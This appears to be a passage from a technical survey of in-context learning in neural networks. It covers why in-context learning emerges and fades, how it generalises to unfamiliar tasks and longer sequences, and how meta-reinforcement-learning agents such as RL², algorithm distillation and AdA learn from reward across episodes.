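*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence had two labelled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 classes.

After in-context learning faded, the network still depended on its context. On the no-match test, it gave the correct label 0.08% of the time. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. It had learned which label goes with each class, but could use this knowledge only to choose among labels in the context. The 2025 paper calls this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning".

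Both strategies use the second layer in nearly the same way, to find a label and copy it to the output. The difference lies in the first layer:

1. During in-context learning, first-layer heads attend to the image before each label, as in the induction-head circuit.
2. During the hybrid strategy, those heads attend to the label itself. The second layer then looks for the label that went with the query's class in training.

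To check this, Singh and colleagues took networks from different points in training and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of training. This hardly changed the behaviour of networks taken after the earliest phase. When the researchers instead froze the first layer partway through training, the balance between the strategies stayed as it was at that point. The switch between strategies therefore happens in the first layer.

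Sharing a second layer also lets one strategy help the other. With shuffled labels, where only in-context learning works, the small network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy.

That second layer might have been useful because of earlier in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer also made in-context learning possible, but only when taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies did not bring in-context learning back.

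These results may explain why Kirsch and colleagues could remove a plateau by keeping the labels fixed in part of each batch. Training on fixed labels could help the network form components that in-context learning also needs, though nobody has checked this in their networks.

### A simple model of the race

The 2025 paper reduces these interactions to four vectors that gradient descent has to learn. In simplified notation, the loss is

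$$\mathcal{L} = \big(E_1(a,b,c) + \mu\big)\, E_2(d,b,c) + \alpha\, \|a\|^2 \|d\|^2.$$

$E_1$ is the error of in-context learning and $E_2$ is the error of the hybrid. Both depend on $b$ and $c$, which represent the shared second layer, while $a$ and $d$ represent the competing uses of the first layer. The last term penalises having both uses at once. In the simulations, $a$ had 20 entries and $d$ had 160, which made the hybrid slower to learn.

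If $\mu$ is positive, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero. In-context learning then forms first and later disappears. If $\mu$ is zero, both routes are equally good in the end, and the faster one stays.

This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. Singh and colleagues made matching easier by putting the exact query image in the context instead of another picture from its class. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. Even without this change, though, it fades so slowly in the larger network that it hadn't disappeared by the end of the comparison.

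The detailed circuit may not apply everywhere. In one setting, adding feed-forward layers to the small network made in-context learning fade and then return. Dragutinović and colleagues found that in-context learning can also fade in a network with one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, where the cause can't be two attention layers switching roles. They trained the network on a fixed number of rules for dividing inputs into classes. In-context learning appeared and then faded with 4, 8 or 16 rules, but was more persistent with 512 or 2,048.

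### Which route has the lower error

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account that doesn't depend on the circuit. Its model has one predictor that uses only the query, another that uses only the labels in the context, and a gate that chooses between them for each input.

The stored predictor improves with practice. After $N_x$ training examples of an input $x$, with $C$ possible labels, its loss above the unavoidable minimum is at most about

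$$\frac{C-1}{2}\,\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}.$$

The context predictor averages the labels in the context, weighted by similarity to the query. If $k$ of the $L$ labels are wrong for the query, its loss can't fall below

$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k + (L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt{B}}} + \epsilon(C-1),$$

where $B$ limits how sharply it can distinguish inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small probability that it always gives to every label. More training can't remove this minimum.

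With ten classes, eight context examples of which four are irrelevant, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the context predictor's loss is at least 0.127. If each input has one correct label, the stored predictor's bound falls to about 0.119 after 200 examples, so by then the gate should favour stored labels. A rare input may take far longer to reach 200 examples, and until then the context can give better predictions.

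Chan and colleagues proved that the gate can learn this choice during training, because each new training example tests both predictors before they update. They then trained two-layer transformers on five common and five rare classes. As the theory predicts, in-context learning faded as stored labels became accurate, and sooner for common classes, so for a while the network used stored labels for common classes and the context for rare ones. With enough noise in the inputs, stored labels stayed unreliable and in-context learning never faded.

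One Omniglot experiment contradicts the theory. With very noisy images, the ordinary transformer lost its in-context learning even though a network trained to rely on stored labels never became more accurate than one trained to use the context.

The theory also leaves open what happens when both routes can be perfect. In that case, in-context learning lasted for millions of steps on artificial data but partly faded on Omniglot. Chan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of each route matters, which fits the experiment with identical images. But their theory treats the two predictors as separate, so it can't explain why one helps the other form.

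### Regularisation and forgetting

In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of squared weights to the loss, stopped the decline of in-context learning for as long as they trained. In-weights learning faded instead, and too strong a penalty brought the decline back. Penalising only the feed-forward layers or only the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not.

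L2 regularisation doesn't protect every kind of in-context learning. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks can use a token that has no learned meaning. A reader can tell from the sentence "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun, and a network could too. They replaced words with random embeddings in several trained copies of BERT, an early language model, saved at different stages of training. Early in training, the models' activations distinguished nouns from adjectives well, but by the end they did no better than chance.

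In small networks trained on a similar artificial task, L2 regularisation didn't prevent this loss, but "active forgetting" did. This method resets all the token embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, so the network can't rely on meanings stored in them. The network became nearly perfect on unseen tokens, but it could no longer store useful facts about common words in its embeddings, and its performance dropped after each reset.

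Anand and colleagues reduced this drawback by stopping the resets partway through training. The network then stored information about common tokens while still using the context for rare and new ones. The stopping point needs tuning, because when the resets stopped too early, the network only sometimes kept its ability to use context.

They also adapted the idea to GPT-2 large, an already trained language model. During 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings and restored the original embeddings after each step. This substantially improved accuracy on simple logical arguments containing unseen tokens, while ordinary fine-tuning did not. No one has yet tested either method in large-scale training from scratch.

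### Does it happen in large language models?

Anand and colleagues saw the same early loss with new tokens in the language model Pythia-1.4B. This transience is narrow, because a model may still learn well from familiar words.

Additional training can weaken a language model's use of context. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. They then asked each question again with a different, invented city stated in the prompt. The original model gave the invented city all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice and produced a garbled name twice. Stored answers can therefore override the context after deliberate memorisation, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

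Models saved during ordinary training show no general decline in in-context learning so far. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, trained on up to about 4 trillion tokens. Both could copy a repeated label from the first saved version onwards. The larger model later learned the harder task of finding the right label when each label appeared only once. It favoured the correct label by a margin of 0.86 after 630 billion tokens and 0.72 after 3.9 trillion. With only thirty prompts per condition, that small drop is weak evidence of decline.

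*From Copying to Composition* (2026) found that the same 7-billion-weight model improved late in training on a test where it had to compose an answer from the context instead of copying one. The correct answer ranked first on 53% of prompts at the end of the main training stage and on 69% in the released model. The training data also changed in the final stage, so longer training may not be the cause.

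*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) provides the clearest sign of instability. It applied a version of the swapped-label test to OLMo3 and Apertus models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using eight sets of texts sorted by sentiment or topic. As training continued, the models switched back and forth between using memorised labels and using the labels in the prompt. The 32-billion-weight OLMo3 model generalised consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens of training than after 4.9 trillion. These swings differ from the slow, one-way decline in the small networks, but they too can leave a later version of a model worse at learning from its context than an earlier one.

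## Unfamiliar tasks and longer sequences

A network that learns well from its context can still fail when the test differs from its training. Suppose a network trains on slightly noisy straight lines through the origin, with slopes and inputs between −1 and 1 and 50 examples per episode. The test could then differ in four ways:

| Change | Example | What the exact Bayesian predictor does |
|---|---|---|
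| New inputs | Inputs as large as 10 | Still predicts optimally |
| New tasks of a known kind | A line with slope 3 | Settles on a slope near 1 |
| A new kind of task | A sine wave | Fits the wave with a line of slope between −1 and 1 |
| A longer sequence | 1,000 examples | Still predicts optimally |

The Bayesian guarantee is about the average loss over training episodes, so strictly it covers none of these changes.

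The reasons for failure differ. With new inputs or longer sequences, Bayes' rule still gives the best prediction, but training only pushed the network to match that prediction on familiar inputs and lengths. With a slope of 3, Bayes' rule gives the wrong answer, as with the fair coin, because no training task had that slope. To do well on that task, a network has to depart from the ideal predictor for its training tasks.

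### The four changes in a single attention layer

A single layer of linear attention predicts from the average product of inputs and outputs, rescaled by a factor learned in training, so the effect of each change is easy to calculate. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) derives the exact factor for noiseless linear regression. With one input of mean 0 and variance $\lambda$, and $N$ examples per training episode, the layer's prediction after $M$ test examples is

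$$\hat y = \frac{x_q}{\lambda(1 + 2/N)} \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} x_i y_i.$$

If $y_i = w x_i$, the average of $x_i y_i$ is $w$ times the average squared input, so the layer works equally well for slopes of 0.5 and 3. If the examples come from a curve, the layer approximates the best straight line through them. But if the training inputs had variance 1 and the test inputs have variance 4, the average and the prediction are both four times too large. More examples don't correct this, because $\lambda$, which scales the average, is fixed in the weights.

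Longer test sequences reduce error only up to a point. The layer divides its predictions by $1 + 2/N$, which makes them more accurate when it averages over only $N$ examples. A layer trained with $N = 20$ still divides by 1.1 when the test sequence has a million examples, so its predictions remain about 9% too small. For a test sequence of $M$ examples, the error is of order $1/M + 1/N^2$, and increasing $M$ reduces only the first term.

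Varying the spread of the inputs between training episodes doesn't make a single linear layer robust to new inputs, but the same work found that larger, nonlinear transformers were more robust. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also found that a transformer could handle inputs from new directions if its training inputs covered a wide enough range of directions. The transition to generalizing was noisier than in the paper's main experiments, which varied the tasks.

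### Choosing among known kinds of function

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function families. In one mixture, all the functions were linear, half with 20 non-zero coefficients and half with two. After 16 examples, the network predicted each family about as well as a network trained on that family alone. It therefore needed almost no extra examples to identify the family. Networks trained on only one family predicted the other poorly.

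They then trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves of a single input. It fitted examples from either family well, but not examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated and erratic when both contributed substantially.

Very fast and very slow waves also caused erratic predictions. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately rare frequencies, but its predictions got much worse as the frequencies became rarer. Yadlowsky and colleagues plotted predictions for individual functions, which shows the failures clearly but doesn't measure how common or large they are.

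*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a GPT-2 model. On unfamiliar functions, the model behaved as if it had chosen a kind of function from training and fitted that to the examples. It could learn arbitrary new labels from context, which people often take as evidence of learning a new task, but only when there was no other shift between training and test.

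### Covering enough of the task space

Goddard and colleagues kept the kind of task fixed and varied how much of the task space the training covered. Each task was a linear function with ten coefficients whose squares added up to 1, so it corresponded to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap, which contained every point within a certain angle of a fixed pole. The team trained 12 transformers on caps ranging from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) and tested each in narrow bands at different angles from the pole.

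With caps smaller than about 120°, the networks did well only on tasks inside the cap. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the side of the sphere opposite the pole. When the outputs were noisy, the cap had to reach about 135° for this to happen.

Outside the cap, the exact Bayesian predictor can at best choose the closest training task. For a 120° cap and a task directly opposite the pole, that closest task is 60° away, which gives a squared error of $2 - 2\cos 60° = 1$, the same as always answering zero. The transformer's error was far lower, so departing from the Bayesian predictor helped it here. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) likewise found that transformers matched the Bayesian predictor on familiar tasks but not necessarily on shifted ones.

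Specialising had an advantage too. Within their own caps, networks trained on small caps beat least squares when they had only a few examples.

The untrained region was smaller than the angle suggests. Most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it. In three dimensions, the same cap covers only 75%, but the threshold was also about 120°. The threshold therefore seems to depend on the angle rather than on the share of tasks covered. Reducing the network from ten layers to two or three didn't change the threshold either.

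To succeed on new tasks outside the cap, the networks needed many training tasks as well as a wide cap, as the earlier experiments on task diversity would suggest. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks, each on 4 to 2,048 tasks, using caps of every size. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap, while those trained on many tasks from a small cap succeeded only inside it. Similar transitions appeared at about 135° for classification and at about 60° or 135° for small nonlinear networks, depending on how the parameters were drawn.

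### Whether the two results conflict

The results are compatible because the two studies changed different things. Least squares solves every linear task on the sphere, so a network that has learned something like it doesn't need training tasks from every region. Goddard and colleagues found that the networks trained on large caps performed much like least squares. In the other study's mixture of lines and waves, no task required fitting both at once.

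Kwon and colleagues propose a more exact condition, which is that the new task must be a combination of training tasks. They prove this for one layer of linear attention with very long contexts. Suppose that the training tasks vary in $q$ independent directions and the test tasks are tilted by an angle $\theta$ out of that space. The squared error then approaches

$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The layer learns the part of the task that lies in the familiar directions and misses the rest. With $q = 10$ and no noise, always answering zero gives an error of 10, while the layer's error is 0 at 0°, 2.5 at 30° and 10 at 90°.

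This condition can't be sufficient for ordinary transformers. Networks trained on tasks from a 15° cap failed outside it, even though combinations of those tasks can produce every linear function. The sum of a line and a wave is also a combination of training functions.

Kwon and colleagues did find that a GPT-2 model could combine functions in a simpler case. After training on multiples of three fixed cosine functions, one function at a time, the model could fit sums of all three, which only required estimating three coefficients. In the experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the frequency of the wave was also unknown, so fitting the sum required a harder calculation than fitting either part. This probably explains the different outcomes, though nobody has tested it by fixing the frequency in their experiment.

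### Errors beyond the trained length

Genewein and colleagues trained the networks in their 2023 coin-switching experiments on sequences of 256 flips and also tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. The gap between every architecture and the exact algorithm widened gradually as the sequences grew, but it widened least for the LSTMs, with or without a memory stack. An LSTM's predictions on 512 flips were still close to optimal.

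Some of this decline came from a change in the tasks, because the most likely switching points depended on sequence length. To measure the effect, Genewein and colleagues compared networks trained on 32 flips with networks trained at each test length. The networks trained on 32 flips did worse at both shorter and longer lengths.

Transformers have an additional difficulty with length. Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so designers usually add a position encoding, which marks where each item is in the sequence. If the encoding is a separate learned vector for each position, the vectors for positions beyond the training length are untrained. Liu and colleagues found that removing the position encoding greatly improved regression on unseen lengths. Regression doesn't need the encoding because the order of the examples carries no information. A network predicting flips of a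 coin whose bias changes does need to know the order, because recent flips matter more than old ones.

Position encoding can't be the whole explanation, since LSTMs don't use it and also got worse. An LSTM applies the same update at every step, but its state can reach values that never occurred in training. The transformer in the coin experiments also got worse, even though it encoded the distances between items instead of their absolute positions.

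A longer context can also do harm when the relationship between inputs and outputs differs greatly from the one in training. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) trained transformers on noisy linear regression with 32 inputs, then changed this relationship at test time. Longer contexts lowered the error when the change was mild but raised it when the change was severe.

### Forgetting an earlier task within a sequence

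Long sequences may also contain several tasks. Irie and colleagues found that a network that learns two tasks in the same sequence can completely forget the first after learning the second, a failure they call in-context catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting occurs in the network's state, whereas ordinary catastrophic forgetting occurs in the weights, when gradient descent on a new task overwrites what they store about an old one.

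Their network contained matrices that rewrite themselves using a form of the delta rule as examples arrive. The matrices are part of the network's state, and the outer loop trains only their starting values. Each training sequence held 75 labelled images for task A and then 75 for task B. One task used Omniglot characters and the other photographs, with the same five labels for both.

Let $S_A$ be the state after task A and $S_{AB}$ the state after both tasks. The full training loss is

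$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A, S_A) - \log p(y_B \mid x_B, S_{AB}) - \log p(y_A \mid x_A, S_{AB}).$$

The last term tests retention by querying the network on task A again after task B. Without this term, accuracy on task A dropped to about 20%, which is chance, once the network had read task B. Adding the term let the network retain task A with a state of the same size, so lack of memory didn't cause the drop.

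Irie and colleagues also tracked retention in networks trained without the last term. As soon as a network could learn both kinds of task, its loss on the earlier task began to rise. They suggest that gradient descent more easily produces a learning algorithm that ignores old tasks than one that preserves them.

The next table comes from tests on datasets that weren't in training. It gives the percentage of correct answers on the first task, five handwritten digits, as the network went on to read photographs, five other digits and clothing images:

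| Tasks read | Trained on 2 tasks, no retention term | Trained on 2 tasks, with retention | Trained on 3 tasks, with retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.1 | 75.4 | 89.7 |
| 2 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 64.5 | 82.2 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 64.3 | 78.9 |

The network trained on two tasks with retention even improved on the digits after it read the photographs. But accuracy on new tasks fell in all three networks. The one trained on three tasks labelled 59.2% of clothing images correctly when clothing was the only task, but only 30.1% when it came fourth. Averaged over all four tasks, the networks scored 30.0%, 43.9% and 50.9%.

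In a standard test, a network learns five tasks in a row, each with two new digits, and the final network must choose among all ten digits. After further training on sequences of five tasks, the network scored 84.3%. The best rival that also stored no old examples scored 79.0%, and plain gradient descent scored 19.5%. The method did much worse on harder images, scoring 68.3% on five tasks with two classes of photographs each, even with features from a large pretrained image network.

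Longer sequences also remained a problem. On sequences of two-class Omniglot tasks, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, accuracy fell from 92.3% with five tasks to 82.0% with ten and 67.6% with twenty. More examples per task could also lower accuracy. A network trained on five examples per class scored 74.6% on the ten-digit test with five examples per class and 65.5% with fifteen.

The most direct remedy is to train on sequences as long as those the network will process in use. In a version of the digit test with only two labels, further training on five-task sequences raised accuracy from 72.2% to 84.3%. However, Irie and colleagues had used digits to choose which saved version of the network to keep. When they used photographs instead, accuracy rose only to 75.2%, so longer training sequences alone may explain little of the gain. They also suggest carrying the state over from one training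 batch to the next, which would train the network on sequences of any length, but they haven't tested this.

### Tests to run before relying on a network

Random new tasks from the training distribution won't reveal any of these failures. Each one needs its own test:

| Change | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Rescale or shift the inputs of familiar tasks. | The error stays high however many examples the network receives. |
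| New tasks of a known kind | Keep a whole region of the task space out of training. | The error grows with distance from the training tasks. |
| A new kind of task | Combine known families and try extreme parameter values. | A simple curve fitted to the same examples predicts better. |
| A longer sequence | Continue well past the trained length and measure the error at each position. | The error rises after the trained length. |
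| Several tasks in one sequence | Return to the first task after the second. | Accuracy on the first task falls towards chance. |

For tasks of a known kind, Goddard and colleagues summarize the test as a single number, the standard deviation of the error across test regions divided by the average error. They treat a value below 0.5 as a sign that the network has learned a general method. This works for their linear tasks because every direction on the sphere is equally difficult. When some regions are harder for any method, researchers need to compare the network's error with that of a conventional method fitted to the same examples.

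## Agents that learn from reward across episodes

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a prediction task, a network's outputs affect which examples it receives. The network, called an agent, chooses actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It isn't told which action is correct, and it can find out what reward an action gives only by trying it. It therefore has to balance exploration, acting to gain information, against exploitation, using whatever looks best so far.

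Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many such tasks until it can learn a new one from its own actions and rewards without changing its weights. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented the modern memory-based version at about the same time.

### The training procedure

Many tasks allow several attempts, such as repeated runs through the same maze. Researchers often call each run an episode. Here "attempt" means one run, and "episode" keeps its earlier meaning of everything that happens on one task before the memory resets. Training then works as follows:

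1. Draw a task from the task distribution and reset the memory.
2. At each step, give the network the current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. Duan and colleagues also add a signal that marks the end of an attempt.
3. Sample an action from the network's output probabilities and carry it out.
4. When an attempt ends, restart the task but keep the memory.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, draw a new task. Once a batch of episodes is complete, use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to change the weights so that the total reward per episode tends to rise.

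The algorithms used in step 5 estimate a gradient of roughly this form:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_w(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$, and $G_t$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, usually minus an estimate of the expected reward. Actions followed by unusually high reward become more probable. Because $G_t$ includes reward from later attempts in the episode, an action in the first attempt can get credit for a success in the second.

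The agent has to receive the reward as an input as well as being trained to maximise it. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the inputs, their agents did no better than chance on any bandit task.

### Why exploration can be learned

A bandit is a task with several arms, like the levers of slot machines, that pay out with unknown probabilities. In a two-armed example, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and in each episode either arm is equally likely to be the better one. The first pull is a guess and earns 0.5 on average.

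If that pull wins, the probability that the agent has found the better arm is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

If the first pull wins, pulling the same arm again earns $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ on average. If it loses, the other arm is the better one with probability 0.9, so switching also earns 0.82 on average. An agent without memory can't use the result of the first pull, so it still earns 0.5 on average.

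Staying after a win and switching after a loss keeps earning 0.82 on every later pull, because the rule uses only the latest result. An agent that remembers all the results earns 0.878 on the fourth pull and approaches 0.9 after that. Nobody has to program either strategy. If a network happens to repeat winning pulls slightly more often than losing ones, its episodes earn more, and gradient descent strengthens the tendency.

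Both arms of this bandit are equally informative, so exploring costs nothing. Wang and colleagues also built a bandit in which information has a price. Ten of its eleven arms could be the target, which pays 5, while the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and its payout is always a tenth of the target's number, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. An episode has only five pulls. These are the average rewards for four strategies:

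| Strategy | First pull | All five pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Guess among the ten arms every time | 1.40 | 7.00 |
| Try new arms until one pays 5, then stay | 1.40 | 11.00 |
| Pull the informative arm, then guess anyway | 0.55 | 6.15 |
| Pull the informative arm, then use its number | 0.55 | 20.55 |

The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then the target four times. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, never pulls the informative arm, even with the correct prior, because it chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, and the informative arm is never the best.

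The general rule for an ideal agent with belief $b$ about the current task is to choose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a \mid b) = \sum_r p(r \mid a, b)\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid b')\Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after seeing reward $r$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Exploration needs no separate bonus, because the second term already includes whatever the new information is worth. Maximising total reward across tasks therefore favours Bayes-optimal action, just as minimising log loss favours Bayesian prediction.

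### How close trained agents come to the optimum

Mikulik and colleagues tested this on their four reward tasks, all two-armed bandits. Several strategies can be equally good, so they compared average rewards instead of action probabilities. The LSTM agents earned almost exactly as much reward as the optimal agent, after ten times as many training steps as the prediction tasks had needed.

Duan and colleagues used larger bandits, with each arm's probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new problems:

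| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payout, and the bonus is larger for arms it has pulled less often. The Gittins index is optimal when rewards are discounted and the pulls never end. Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index and ended each episode after a fixed number of pulls, which is why RL² could beat it in short episodes.

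On bandit problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² achieved only 88% of the Gittins method's improvement over random play. When Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method, so the network could represent a near-optimal strategy that reinforcement learning had not found.

Both groups also tested agents in mazes seen from a first-person view. Duan and colleagues gave the agent two attempts to find a target in the same small maze. In 1,000 new mazes, its average successful path fell from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the path fell from 180 steps to 152. These figures come from the best training run, and other runs varied greatly. Wang and colleagues used a fixed maze whose goal moved between episodes. Their agent took about 100 steps to first find the goal and about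 30 on later visits, while a network without memory didn't improve.

### Imitating a learning process

Two other training methods replace reinforcement learning in the outer loop with supervised learning. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks. They saved every action, observation and reward as the agent improved from unskilled to skilled. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, using the usual log loss.

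The recorded behaviour improves over each history, so to predict it accurately, the network must infer what a slightly better learner would do next. On a new task, the transformer takes the actions it predicts, and the results fill its context. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to improve as its context filled, because its training data contained no examples of learning.

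One test of algorithm distillation was a dark room with an invisible goal, which the agent could locate only by receiving a reward there. In another, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There were 6,561 possible tasks of this kind, fewer than 2,000 of which were in the training data. Algorithm distillation matched the final performance of RL² in these rooms and came within 13% of it in a three-dimensional water maze. The context had to span two to four attempts for near-optimal learning.

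The transformer also learned in fewer steps than the algorithm it had copied, because the saved histories it trained on made that algorithm look faster than it was. Some source algorithms ran many copies of the agent in parallel, and each copy's history showed the benefit of experience gathered by all of them. When there was a single copy, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt, which had a similar effect. The source algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores.

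### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to output the best action directly. Each training example contains a set of interactions $D$ with one task, a query situation $s$ and the optimal action $a^*$ for that situation. The loss is

$$-\sum_j \log \pi_w(a^* \mid s, D_j),$$

where $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions. The interactions can come from random behaviour, since the network doesn't have to imitate them. Given random interactions worth an average reward of 1.1 in a dark room, this decision-pretrained transformer earned 61.5 on goals outside its training set.

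The transformer also explores, although nothing in the loss rewards exploration. At the start of a new task, many actions could be optimal, so the predicted probabilities are spread out, and sampling from them tries different actions. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities concentrate on fewer actions. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a network that fits its training distribution perfectly, choosing actions this way is the same as posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. For tasks with several steps, their proof needs a small change to the training. On five-armed bandits, the transformer performed as well as Thompson sampling and UCB.

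This exploration isn't always efficient. In the two-armed example, the transformer would give the arm favoured by the first result a probability of 0.9. Sampling from that prediction gives an expected reward of 0.756 on the second pull, less than the 0.82 from always taking the favoured arm. The transformer would also never give up immediate reward for information in the eleven-armed bandit, because the informative arm is never the correct label.

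| Route | What training needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning (RL²) | Tasks the agent can practise on | The outer loop may not find a good strategy |
| Algorithm distillation | Complete learning histories | The source algorithm largely determines how the agent explores |
| Decision pretraining | Optimal actions for the training tasks | It explores only through uncertainty about the best action |

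The training actions don't have to be exactly optimal. Lee and colleagues got about the same performance with actions from agents trained on each task by ordinary reinforcement learning. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proves that transformers can represent several standard algorithms, including Thompson sampling for bandits whose payouts depend linearly on known features. It also shows that transformers can learn these algorithms through supervised training, given enough data and recorded behaviour that isn't too different from the expert's.

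### AdA: the approach at large scale

The largest of these experiments is *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team. Their agent, AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world and sees it as pixels. Each task has its own terrain, goal and rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and combining the wrong objects can destroy one it needs.

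AdA is a transformer whose single-player version has 353 million weights. It trained by reinforcement learning for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six attempts per episode and 10 to 40 seconds per attempt. For the first four billion steps, it also learned to match a smaller agent trained earlier.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On more than 80% of them, it did better on its last attempt when it was given more attempts, and it kept improving with up to 13, more than it had in training. With a single attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another,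 which was extremely rare in training.

Attention was essential, since a plain recurrent network of the same total size didn't adapt. Sampling training tasks at random gave poor results because most were too easy or too hard to learn from. The best method kept an archive of tasks on which AdA's last attempt seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible, and replaced them as AdA improved. A pool of 25 billion tasks also gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for the larger of two networks. The team ran each of these comparisons from a single random start, after finding that results varied little between starts.

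*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early agents did well only on tasks similar to those in training. One hypothesis is that these agents identified the closest training task and acted as if they were facing it. Newer agents, including AdA, generalise better, but the survey lists why they do as an open problem.

### Language models that improve over repeated attempts

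A language-model agent can keep its earlier attempts in its context as text. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, to use these earlier attempts. The model gets up to three attempts at the same problem. After each failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, and its context then includes both the reflection and the record of the attempt.

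The reward for an action in attempt $n$ includes discounted reward from later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m > n} \gamma^{\,m-n} g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the reward from the whole of attempt $m$. With their default $\gamma$ of 0.6, a first attempt that fails still earns credit of 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds with reward 1, or 0.36 if only the third does. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give it nothing.

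The tests included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Minesweeper and a simulated shopping website. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within one, two and three attempts, compared with the best ordinary method:

| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
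| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Shopping | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Shopping | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

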